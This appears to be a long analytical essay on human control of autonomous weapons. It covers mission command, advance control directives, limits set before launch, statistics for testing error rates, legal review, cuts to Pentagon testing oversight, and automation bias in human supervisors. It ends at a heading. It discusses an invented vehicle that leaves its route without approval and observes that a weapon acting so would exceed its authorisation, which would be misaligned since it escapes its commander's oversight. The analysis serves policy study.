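Armed forces distinguish command, which covers authority, responsibility and the purpose of a mission, from control, which covers its execution. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that a human should keep command and delegate much of control. Their model is "mission command", the practice in many Western armies in which an officer states the aim, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out the method. They object that continuous human control depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed armies want from autonomy.

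Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story about an unmanned vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval, which the commander gives afterwards. They present this as the kind of initiative expected from a human subordinate.

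For an ambulance, that is probably the right result. A weapon that behaved the same way would be exceeding its authorisation when nobody could object. The Pentagon's directive would require it to break off or request new instructions. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which officers and soldiers build through shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues accept that such trust does not apply to machines. They substitute the commander's confidence in a system that others have trained, evaluated and certified, so their standard is only as good as that certification.

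The term comes from an earlier, more cautious proposal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) wanted commanders to remain responsible for systems that act too fast for a human to follow, or so slowly that a human stops paying attention. She proposed that people do the thinking before the mission, when they can do it properly.

### Control set before launch

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. They would slow down fast systems in simulation, and speed up slow ones, until people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the system and the conditions it needs, list the authorised missions and actions, record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, identify who is responsible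 for which functions, and specify what the system must log for later review. Devitt adds that a commander who signs a directive based on partial or misleading information has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the result.

The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. After more than 40 years, ample evidence shows that patients' directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation covers every combination of circumstances. She replies that machines, unlike patients, cannot change their minds, and that their makers can restrict what they do. This only partly addresses the problem, since the medical plans failed largely because the situation changed, and situations change at least as quickly in war. An advance directive is more promising for a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship,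 one of her examples, than for a search among villages.

Wood (2026) makes the fullest case that people can control a weapon without live oversight in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, first published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. He argues that people control a weapon if its attacks follow from their choices and they can foresee and shape the results. In his view, control depends on who sets the rules the weapon follows, not on whether anyone is watching when it attacks.

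Commanders can limit an autonomous weapon in several ways. Hardware sets the firmest limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also use timers and boundaries to restrict when and where the weapon may search, and they can limit the number of strikes by launching only a set number of single-use munitions.

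Setting limits on targets takes more skill. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but tanks may still be out. They could add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before an attack. On soft ground, where even tanks cause little vibration, they might have to switch off the vibration sensor and decide whether the remaining evidence was good enough. They could also load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack.

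Schraagen reaches a similar position in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), drawing on the study of how people work with machines. He points out that even a weapon that selects its own targets does so within parameters that humans have programmed, and that these bounds make meaningful human control possible.

Wood also criticises the tracking condition. He argues that he controls his office thermostat even though it keeps the room at 72°F when a visiting colleague's illness is a good reason to make it warmer. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air also controls the rifle, but is using it with gross negligence. Wood adds that the law has never required a weapon to respond to moral reasons.

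The two sides are closer than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander can be in control of a weapon that does not account for many moral considerations, if the commander wants to use it that way. And if the man with the rifle counts as being in control, then we cannot use control alone to judge whether an attack is acceptable. Wood's account relies mostly on a further requirement, that users be competent enough to foresee what the weapon will do and to limit it accordingly. He concedes that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow.

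The main objection to Wood's view also concerns time. Christian Enemark's 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, discusses Israel's Harpy drone, which attacks only radars and cannot exceed a set flight time or leave a set area. But it is apparently not designed to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar, so it can kill them while staying within all these limits. Wood compares such risks to those of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing and where civilians might also be sheltering. But the soldier's information is only a few seconds old when the grenade explodes, whereas the Harpy crew's may be hours old when the drone strikes.

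Early versions of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile searched for targets by themselves inside a box that the operator had drawn on the map. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force urgently ordered a modification that let a human select the target with a laser. The missile's accuracy had not declined, but limiting the search area did not give its users enough control in a campaign fought among civilians.

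### The standards applied to the loitering munition

The table sets out what each standard would allow in the three modes of the loitering munition from the earlier example.

| Standard | Operator picks each target | Operator can veto | No operator contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on every attack | Allowed | Not allowed on a strict reading, since software starts the attack | Not allowed |
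| Tracking and tracing | Allowed if the operator understands the system and can judge the target | Allowed if the operator also has time to act on what the video shows | Allowed only where the software can respond to every fact that matters |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed | Allowed if officials consider it appropriate in context | Allowed on the same condition |
| Meaningful human command | Allowed | Allowed within the commander's orders | Allowed within orders or a directive prepared in advance |
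| Control through limits set before launch | Allowed unless the operator merely defers to software | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed if a competent commander sets narrow limits |

The no-contact mode divides the standards most clearly. A rule that a human must decide on every attack excludes it everywhere, even for a five-minute flight over empty desert. Wood regards that rule as a disguised ban and points out that it would also outlaw the missile defences that many states have used for decades. The other standards would permit the desert flight but differ on a six-hour search near a town. The tracking condition would rule out the search because the munition could not respond to an unexpected refugee convoy. Wood would reject it because the commander had not set narrow enough limits. The American wording and the command standard supply no reason of their own to refuse it, so an official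 would have to find one in IHL or in the mission's orders.

Having an operator pick each target does not guarantee human control. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. An operator who approves whatever the software recommends has handed over their will and, by this measure, has less control than a commander who carefully limited an unsupervised weapon. How often operators do this is a question about human performance, but if they do it often, a rule that counts only human approvals will not detect the loss of control.

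### Should requirements follow autonomy or risk?

All these standards leave open whether the demand for control should rise with a weapon's autonomy or with the danger of its use. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini combine the two by setting a high default and relaxing it in defined cases. They use a scale of five levels:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
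2. Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a human can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could permit less human control only by international agreement, through a rule specifying the mission, the type of target, the setting, and the technical features of the weapon. Such a rule might allow Level 4, where a human has only a veto, for a purely defensive system aimed at objects in a sufficiently predictable setting. No other kind of weapon could operate at Level 4. Level 3 might be enough for a target that planners had chosen in advance, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or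 on the high seas, because a human could still check whether anyone was wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour would count in favour of the default, since they make a weapon harder to predict. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the time and area were so narrow that a human really chose the target.

Under this model, the loitering munition could fly only in the mode where the operator picks each target. The veto mode would not be allowed because the munition is an offensive weapon. If the manufacturer added a mode that required the operator to approve each attack, states might agree to allow that mode against a tank column that planners had already identified.

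Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the high default by arguing that nobody can foresee how complex software will behave in every battle, so they place the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. The ICRC instead proposes prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and permitting the rest under strict conditions. A weapon that nobody had thought of would be restricted under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default but allowed, with conditions, under the ICRC's proposals. The drawback of the high default is that states must agree on each exception, so a few objectors could block one for a system that almost everyone considers safe.

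The opposing view starts from two cases. In the first, a warship carries a close-in defence such as Phalanx or Goalkeeper, systems that date from the 1970s and do not use AI. According to Schraagen, operators set limits on the speed and angle of approach, and the system then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches while the crew supervises. In the second, an officer approves a strike on an apartment building in a crowded city. The ship's gun is far more autonomous, at level 4, but it shoots at missiles over water, while the strike the officer approves could kill dozens of civilians. If the purpose of control is to protect people, the officer needs more time, better information and closer scrutiny than the ship's crew.

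Enemark similarly would let the type of target and the surroundings determine the form of control. Where the danger of trusting software too much is high, he favours a "green-light" arrangement, in which an attack needs a human's approval to proceed. Where a long opportunity to intervene matters less, he thinks a "red-light" arrangement may be enough, in which the attack proceeds unless a human stops it. Like Ramos, he thinks less control may be acceptable over the sea or high in the air. He also thinks that in some situations neither arrangement would make it safe to let AI select or attack targets.

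A rule based on risk is harder to apply than these examples suggest, because risk depends on facts that change. Civilians can be present at sea, as the *Vincennes* case showed. Schraagen notes that a close-in defence will also destroy friendly objects that match its settings. Enemark therefore wants any weapon with relaxed control to stay in uncluttered surroundings, or to leave quickly if they become cluttered. Broad categories of risk do not solve the problem. Liu and Xu would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks, require supervision for moderate-risk ones and reserve high-risk decisions for humans, but they class all deployment of autonomous weapons as high-risk. That treats the ship's gun and a drone hunting people in a city alike, which a test based on risk was meant to avoid.

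Inspectors can often tell from a weapon's design whether it can attack without a human, but the danger of a particular mission is an estimate, usually made by the force that wants to fly it. This is a good practical reason to let autonomy trigger a stricter procedure, even if the level of risk then determines what that procedure requires.

Autonomy shows which human tasks no person will perform at the moment of attack, and risk shows how much harm will follow if whatever replaces that person performs them badly. The ship's gun needs less live supervision than the strike in the city. But because no human checks each incoming object, the gun's makers have to do more beforehand to establish that its settings separate missiles from airliners. A rule based only on risk could overlook that work, and one based only on autonomy could allow the city strike with little scrutiny because an officer had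 approved it.

Enemark adds that each function passed from a human to AI can reduce human control, which may fall below an acceptable level well before a weapon is fully autonomous. A government's assurance that it has no fully autonomous weapons therefore does little to show that humans have enough control. He suggests asking whether humans control the selection and attack of targets, whether they can act in time, whether they trust the AI too much, whether it would be fair to blame them for wrongdoing, and whether the weapon's design secures their control.

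Suppose software offers the crew of the loitering munition forty vehicles in ten minutes, and the operator picks one after another from the screen. With an average of 15 seconds for each, the operator may have no real chance to notice that a vehicle is an ambulance. The munition is still semi-autonomous because a human has selected every target. The munition also does badly on Enemark's question about design, whichever mode the crew uses. He considers human control less meaningful if people can easily give it away, and this crew can do so by changing a setting.

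## Testing and legal review when no operator checks the target

An operator who has 15 seconds to check each vehicle will still notice some of the ambulances. Once the crew switches the loitering munition to no-contact mode, no one checks its targets, so the software alone has to be as reliable as the software and the operator were together. Its makers have to establish that before launch, and how much extra testing this takes depends on how good the operator was at catching the software's mistakes.

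### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose the software wrongly selects a protected object, such as an ambulance or a tractor, in a share *p* of engagements, and a human reviewer catches a share *h* of those errors. The munition then attacks a protected object in *p*(1 − *h*) of engagements. With *p* at 1% and *h* at 90%, that is 1 in 1,000. To keep that rate without the reviewer, the software has to make a tenth as many errors.

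A reviewer who catches only half of the software's errors adds much less safety, because halving the software's error rate would make up for removing the reviewer. Reviewers who trust the software too much may catch very few errors. Removing them would then add little risk, but the weapon was already less safe than their presence suggested.

*h* has to be estimated from the errors this particular software makes. Smoke that hides a red cross from the recognition software probably also hides it from a person watching the same video, so a reviewer who catches easy mistakes may be of little help with hard ones.

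In veto mode, the reviewer can stop an attack only while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link in 30% of engagements and the munition attacks anyway, a reviewer who would otherwise catch 90% of the errors catches 63% (0.7 × 0.9). Review then reduces a 1% error rate to 0.37%.

### How many trials it takes

No test can prove that software never errs, but a long run without errors makes a high error rate implausible. If the software errs in a share *r* of engagements and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

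*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*).

Demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials, and 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. The number of trials is about 3/*r*, where *r* is the error rate, so demonstrating a tenfold lower error rate takes about ten times as many trials.

The 95% means that software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would get through 2,995 trials without an error at most 5% of the time. Good software can also fail this test. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. Testers could plan to tolerate one error, but they would then need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence. If engineers change the software in response to an error, the result is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

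An operator reduces this burden because testers can examine the software and the operator separately. They need 299 error-free trials to show that the software errs less than 1 time in 100. They can test the operator by planting wrong targets among the right ones. By the same formula, the operator must catch 29 in a row to show a miss rate below 1 in 10. Keeping 95% confidence in both findings together raises the numbers to 368 and 36, for a total of 404 trials, which is less than a seventh of what software without an operator needs.

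The table applies this to the loitering munition, with a limit of 1 wrong attack in 1,000 engagements. In the first mode, the software proposes vehicles and the operator picks among them.

| | Operator picks each target | Operator can veto, link holds 70% of the time | No operator contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of software errors caught | 90% | 63% | None |
| Highest software error rate allowed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 1,000 |
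| Error-free software trials for 95% confidence | 299 | 1,107 | 2,995 |

The saving depends on how closely tests with planted errors match real use. Operators who know they are being tested may look harder than they would at the end of a night shift, and testers may plant errors that are easier to spot than real ones.

### Why real tests prove less

The formula assumes that every trial resembles the fighting to come. In another invented case, the munition errs 1 time in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 time in 50 in fog, and all the trials take place in clear weather. It has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If a tenth of its engagements in combat are in fog, its error rate there is about 1 in 480, about twice the limit it appeared to meet. More trials in clear weather would not reveal the problem. Software that tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them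 would also pass any test in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not.

Enemies make this worse because they look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then create them. If they learn that a hot engine triggers the tank profile, they could put heaters in parked civilian vans to draw munitions away from real tanks. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 on the test range is almost no guide to how the weapon would perform on a street full of such vans. Testers should have a team play the enemy and try to fool the weapon, but if the team fails, that shows only that it found no trick in the time it had.

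Trials also provide less evidence when they repeat one another. Suppose a manufacturer reports 3,000 successful trials, made up of 50 scenes filmed 60 times each from slightly different angles. If the software always gives the same answer for the same scene, these amount to 50 independent trials, which can rule out only error rates above 5.8%.

Shared errors also matter after a force has bought the weapon. A hundred munitions running one model will probably all misidentify the same unusual bus, whereas a hundred human gunners make different mistakes. If each munition has a 0.1% chance of error and the errors are independent, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one goes wrong and almost no chance that many do. If the errors are completely shared, the average number of errors is the same, but there is a 0.1% chance that all hundred munitions go wrong at once, which can destroy a whole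 refugee convoy.

Combat rarely supplies enough cases to establish a weapon's error rate. After the Bakhmut test, piloted drones found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. Even if these were three separate engagements of lawful targets, three successes can rule out only error rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. They also cannot show what the tested drones would have done if an ambulance had driven past.

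### From verification to operational testing

Engineers divide the work into stages that catch different kinds of fault. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that meets it does what its users need. The loitering munition might pass verification by telling tanks from cars and lorries at 500 metres, as specified, but fail validation because nobody who wrote the specification thought of combine harvesters.

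Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use the weapon in realistic conditions, with jamming, decoys and bad weather. A tired crew may set the search area wrongly or misread the display, and such mistakes do not appear when the designers run the trials.

The Department of Defense's directive requires all of these stages for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour from the system as a whole, attack its software as a hacker would, and confirm that its programmers can quickly retrain it on new data. Testing must also reflect an enemy who adapts. These requirements are the same however much the operator does, so an unsupervised weapon needs extra proof because of the arithmetic, not because the directive adds a stage.

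The directive gives no maximum error rate. Under it, the Pentagon's research chief is to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Pentagon also counts unacceptable harm to bystanders. For weapons that need senior approval, the standard of testing must match the possible consequences of such an attack. This is sensible, because a missile interceptor over open water should not have to meet the same error limit as a munition near a town. But if officials never have to state a limit, they can call almost any result acceptable.

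Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The directive requires the weapon's owners to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests, and to check after any change that critical safety features still work. It places special emphasis on the weapon's "operating states", which for the loitering munition might be searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. A new state requires its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states, such as an update that lets the munition go from tracking to attacking after losing its link, may require new operational testing of the whole system.

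This scheme suits conventional software better than a trained model. Retraining can change which objects a model classifies as tanks and which as tractors without changing the system's states or the transitions between them. The directive still requires "appropriate" testing of the new version, but officials have to decide whether that means rerunning 50 old scenes overnight or finding 3,000 new ones.

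### The legal review under Article 36

Legal reviewers also use test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require the state to publish its conclusion. The duty applies to states, not to the companies that design and build weapons, according to Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table, not the final gate*. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but as a matter of policy it has reviewed its weapons under the law of war since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, 2026, *Winning by the Rules*).

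A lawyer reviewing a rifle can check whether it shoots straight and whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering, and leave the choice of target to the soldier. In the munition's no-contact mode, the target profile and recognition software partly determine what it attacks, so the lawyer has to examine them as well. The lawyer needs to know which vehicles match the profile, how often the software mistakes a protected vehicle for a tank and in what light, and whether the munition breaks off its attack when its sensors degrade.

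The words "some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve the munition for tanks in open country and refuse it for trucks near a town. Such conditions are useful only if the tests support them. Suppose the reviewer wants separate evidence for desert and farmland, by day and by night. To show fewer than 1 error in 1,000 with the same confidence for each of the four combinations, the testers need 2,995 trials per combination, or 11,980 in total.

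A legal reviewer cannot determine in advance that an attack will be lawful, because proportionality depends on the circumstances at the time. The review only sets limits on a commander's use of the weapon.

### Software that changes after the review

A review covers a particular version of a weapon, and a munition that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the version that passed. Lundgren and Wood therefore doubt that armed forces could test such a weapon well enough to field it.

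A reviewer could still reach some conclusions about such a weapon. Its fuel limits how far it can fly, and its warhead limits the size of the explosion, whatever the software learns. Engineers could also separate the part that learns from the part that selects targets, so that the munition adapted its steering to the wind but used a fixed target profile. The reviewer could then approve the fixed part if tests showed that the learning part could not affect it. If the target profile changed in flight, the reviewer would have to judge every profile it might turn into, and no practical number of trials could cover them all.

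Most updates happen on the ground, where engineers retrain a model and release a new version. The directive requires a legal review of an intended acquisition, procurement or modification, so a significant update needs another review. For weapons that need senior approval, the directive says the earlier approval no longer applies if the new version's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved.

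A munition approved for use against tanks in open country would probably need a new review if it were adapted to attack ordinary trucks or to operate in city streets, because its targets or environment would change. Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's display would not require one. Retraining the model on new photographs of the same tanks is harder to judge, because the description of the update doesn't show how much the munition's behaviour has changed. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to the data or the training process can alter a large model significantly, often in ways that are hard to trace.

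Comparing the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes is a better guide to what needs review than the size of the update. Computers can run thousands of these comparisons overnight. If the new version treats tractors differently, reviewers know to examine that change. Fresh trials are still necessary, because engineers who keep correcting a model until it passes the same scenes may end up with software that works well on those scenes and few others. Testers therefore need to hold some scenes back and keep collecting new ones.

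A change in what the enemy does can make a weapon's test results outdated even when its software stays the same. For example, last year's results may no longer apply if Russian crews start covering their tanks with a new kind of netting. The directive deals with this through monitoring and further testing, but that depends on someone at the front reporting the change.

### Wood and Hamilton's proposal for faster reviews

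Ukrainian forces can adapt drones and software within days, but the United States and other NATO countries generally cannot, partly because testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version. A firm that retrained its model every week and wanted to demonstrate an error rate below 1 in 1,000 each time would need about 428 error-free trials a day. Wood and Hamilton argue that a review that starts only when a weapon is ready for deployment leaves buyers behind the technology, and that any fault it finds forces the company to redo every later version built on the faulty one.

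Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. The advisers would comment on a design when the company asked, and review would run alongside development from the start. Wood and Hamilton expect this to help with legal review, senior approval and testing, because all three draw on the same evidence. They think time pressure is greatest in the approval process for autonomous weapons.

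Cutting red tape and loosening the rules, the more popular remedies, could remove needed protections, because many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal. Deregulation also can't make a large model easier to test. If a force fields a weapon without knowing how the latest training run changed it, the soldiers and civilians near the weapon bear the risk. A Pump Court barrister who spent twenty years watching weapons arrive in military units similarly complains that some had problems that persisted because nobody asked the legal questions while the design was still cheap to change.

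Early advice from lawyers and officers would probably prevent some expensive mistakes. A lawyer who saw the munition's training data could notice that it contained no ambulances, and the company could fix that within a week rather than after a year of trials. An officer with recent combat experience could tell the engineers which decoys to expect.

But the advisers would take part only at the company's discretion, so a firm in a hurry could leave them out of the most important decisions. Advisers who had helped shape a design would also be poor judges of it, so a government would still need separate people for the formal review. Above all, the proposal, which Wood and Hamilton themselves call "no silver bullet", saves more time on legal questions than on trials. Starting early lets evidence build up, but someone still has to run the trials and check the results.

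### The Pentagon's operational test office

In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks those results. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards.

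In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, by more than half. POGO, a government watchdog group, reported in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office then planned to oversee 152 programmes, down from 251 the year before. It dropped the Army's new rifle, among others. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). These findings cover weapons of all kinds, but a shortage of expertise is likely to do the most harm where testing is newest and hardest, which includes weapons that rely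 on trained models.

The administration then proposed to cut the office's funding as well. The Pentagon's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requested $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in 2027, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million Congress had provided for 2026. Over the same period, regular funding for all military research, development and testing would rise by 51%, from $144.9 billion to $218.8 billion. The office's share would therefore fall from about 23 cents in every $100 to about 5 cents.

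Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. A draft House spending bill from June would have provided $127.4 million, $15 million more than the request but 62% below the 2026 figure (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft in mid-November. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027 but contains no full-year defence budget. The proposed cut had not yet become law, and temporary funding laws generally continue spending at about the previous year's rate, but the office could not plan a year of testing around money that might be cut in March.

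Outsiders can also see much less of the test results. In August 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected, saying that being open about whether major weapons are safe and effective was one of the office's most important functions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defence policy bill, includes a section on the availability of the office's annual reports.

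Senators proposed giving the office more work while its budget was in doubt. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text approved in June by the Senate Armed Services Committee that would write test criteria for autonomous weapons into law. The office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because a weapon that rarely attacks protected vehicles may lock on to them and break off much more often. Each such case gives engineers a fault to correct before anyone dies.

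## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

An operator makes a weapon safer only by catching its errors. The trial numbers for the loitering munition are based on the assumption that the operator catches 90% of the software's errors, but a real operator may catch far fewer.

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on an ambulance that the software has labelled a truck. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the software raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice. The crew of the *Vincennes* did this when they disregarded their ship's computers and shot down an airliner.

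Even an unbiased operator will miss errors if they have only seconds to look or must watch several weapons at once. They will also miss errors if their only information comes from the software they are checking, or if refusing a target would get them in trouble with a commander.

### Control in name only

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes what diplomats in Geneva now call "nominal human control". Designers include a human because a policy requires one, but that person lacks the time, understanding or power to change what the system does.

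The nearest operator may take the blame for a failure that they could hardly have prevented, which shields the people who designed the system and ordered its use. Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. If a munition's operator approves a strike on an ambulance after looking at a blurred picture for 15 seconds, the log will accurately record the decision under the operator's name, but an investigator who reads only the log will blame the wrong person.

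Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that a rule requiring a human at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation. An operator can rarely tell from the final screen that somebody miscategorized a building years earlier.

Boardman and McNeish distinguish real from nominal control using six dimensions that a NATO research team developed. The human needs freedom to choose, a way to change the system's behaviour, and enough time to do so. The human must also understand the situation and the system, and be able to predict what the system will do. A human can meet these conditions to different degrees, so someone with plenty of time can still have almost no control.

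### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated aid led to a series of human and machine failures, and the army's habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the error less likely to be caught.

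The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British accident inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They could have held fire, but if the contact had really been such a missile, waiting could have killed them, and they had little other information to check the display against.

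Researchers cannot tell from two accidents how often Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications, because when a crew correctly overruled the system, there was no accident to investigate. To measure how often people accept wrong advice, they have to know which advice is wrong, and that usually requires an experiment.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft hidden.

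In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In the remaining rounds, participants saw no recommendation and could not change their answer.

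Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that offered advice. People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

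Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on advice than of who relies on it too much.

### West Point cadets

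Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring excessive reliance. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they invited took the same test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

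When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in about 8% of trials and the public in about 18%, according to adjusted estimates. These figures are more useful for judging a supervisor's value than the rates across all these trials, which were 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, because those rates include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44% to 45% of trials, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high because the analysis seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start, saw that the AI agreed, and had no reason to change their answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 such rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn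 and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

More encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still undergoing tests. The public hardly distinguished between the two. A good supervisor trusts a system in proportion to the evidence that it works, and the cadets came closer to doing that than the public did.

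It is uncertain whether their training made the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better at the task during practice, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways that a survey does not measure. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause, and they did not test for errors of omission.

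Participants in this test had to identify the aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had their own answer to compare with it. Real supervision is harder in this respect, because a targeting program that draws a box around a vehicle for a person to approve gives its answer first. The participants also had little at stake. The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey in return for 0.1% of their course points, whereas Bode notes that automation bias grows under the stress and pressure typical of war. Experienced officers may be more skilled than cadets, but 8% looks closer to the best case than to the worst.

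### Interfaces that help, and accuracy that does not

The operator could instead identify the vehicle from unlabeled video before the munition's screen reveals the software's label. A disagreement would trigger a second look. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software are a less reliable safeguard because they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

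Knowledge of AI may also help the people who most need advice. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

More accurate software can make supervision worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. After a thousand correct labels, checking the next one seems pointless. If an update halves the munition's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the operator relaxes and catches 50% of errors instead of 90%, wrong attacks rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400.

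### One operator and ten munitions

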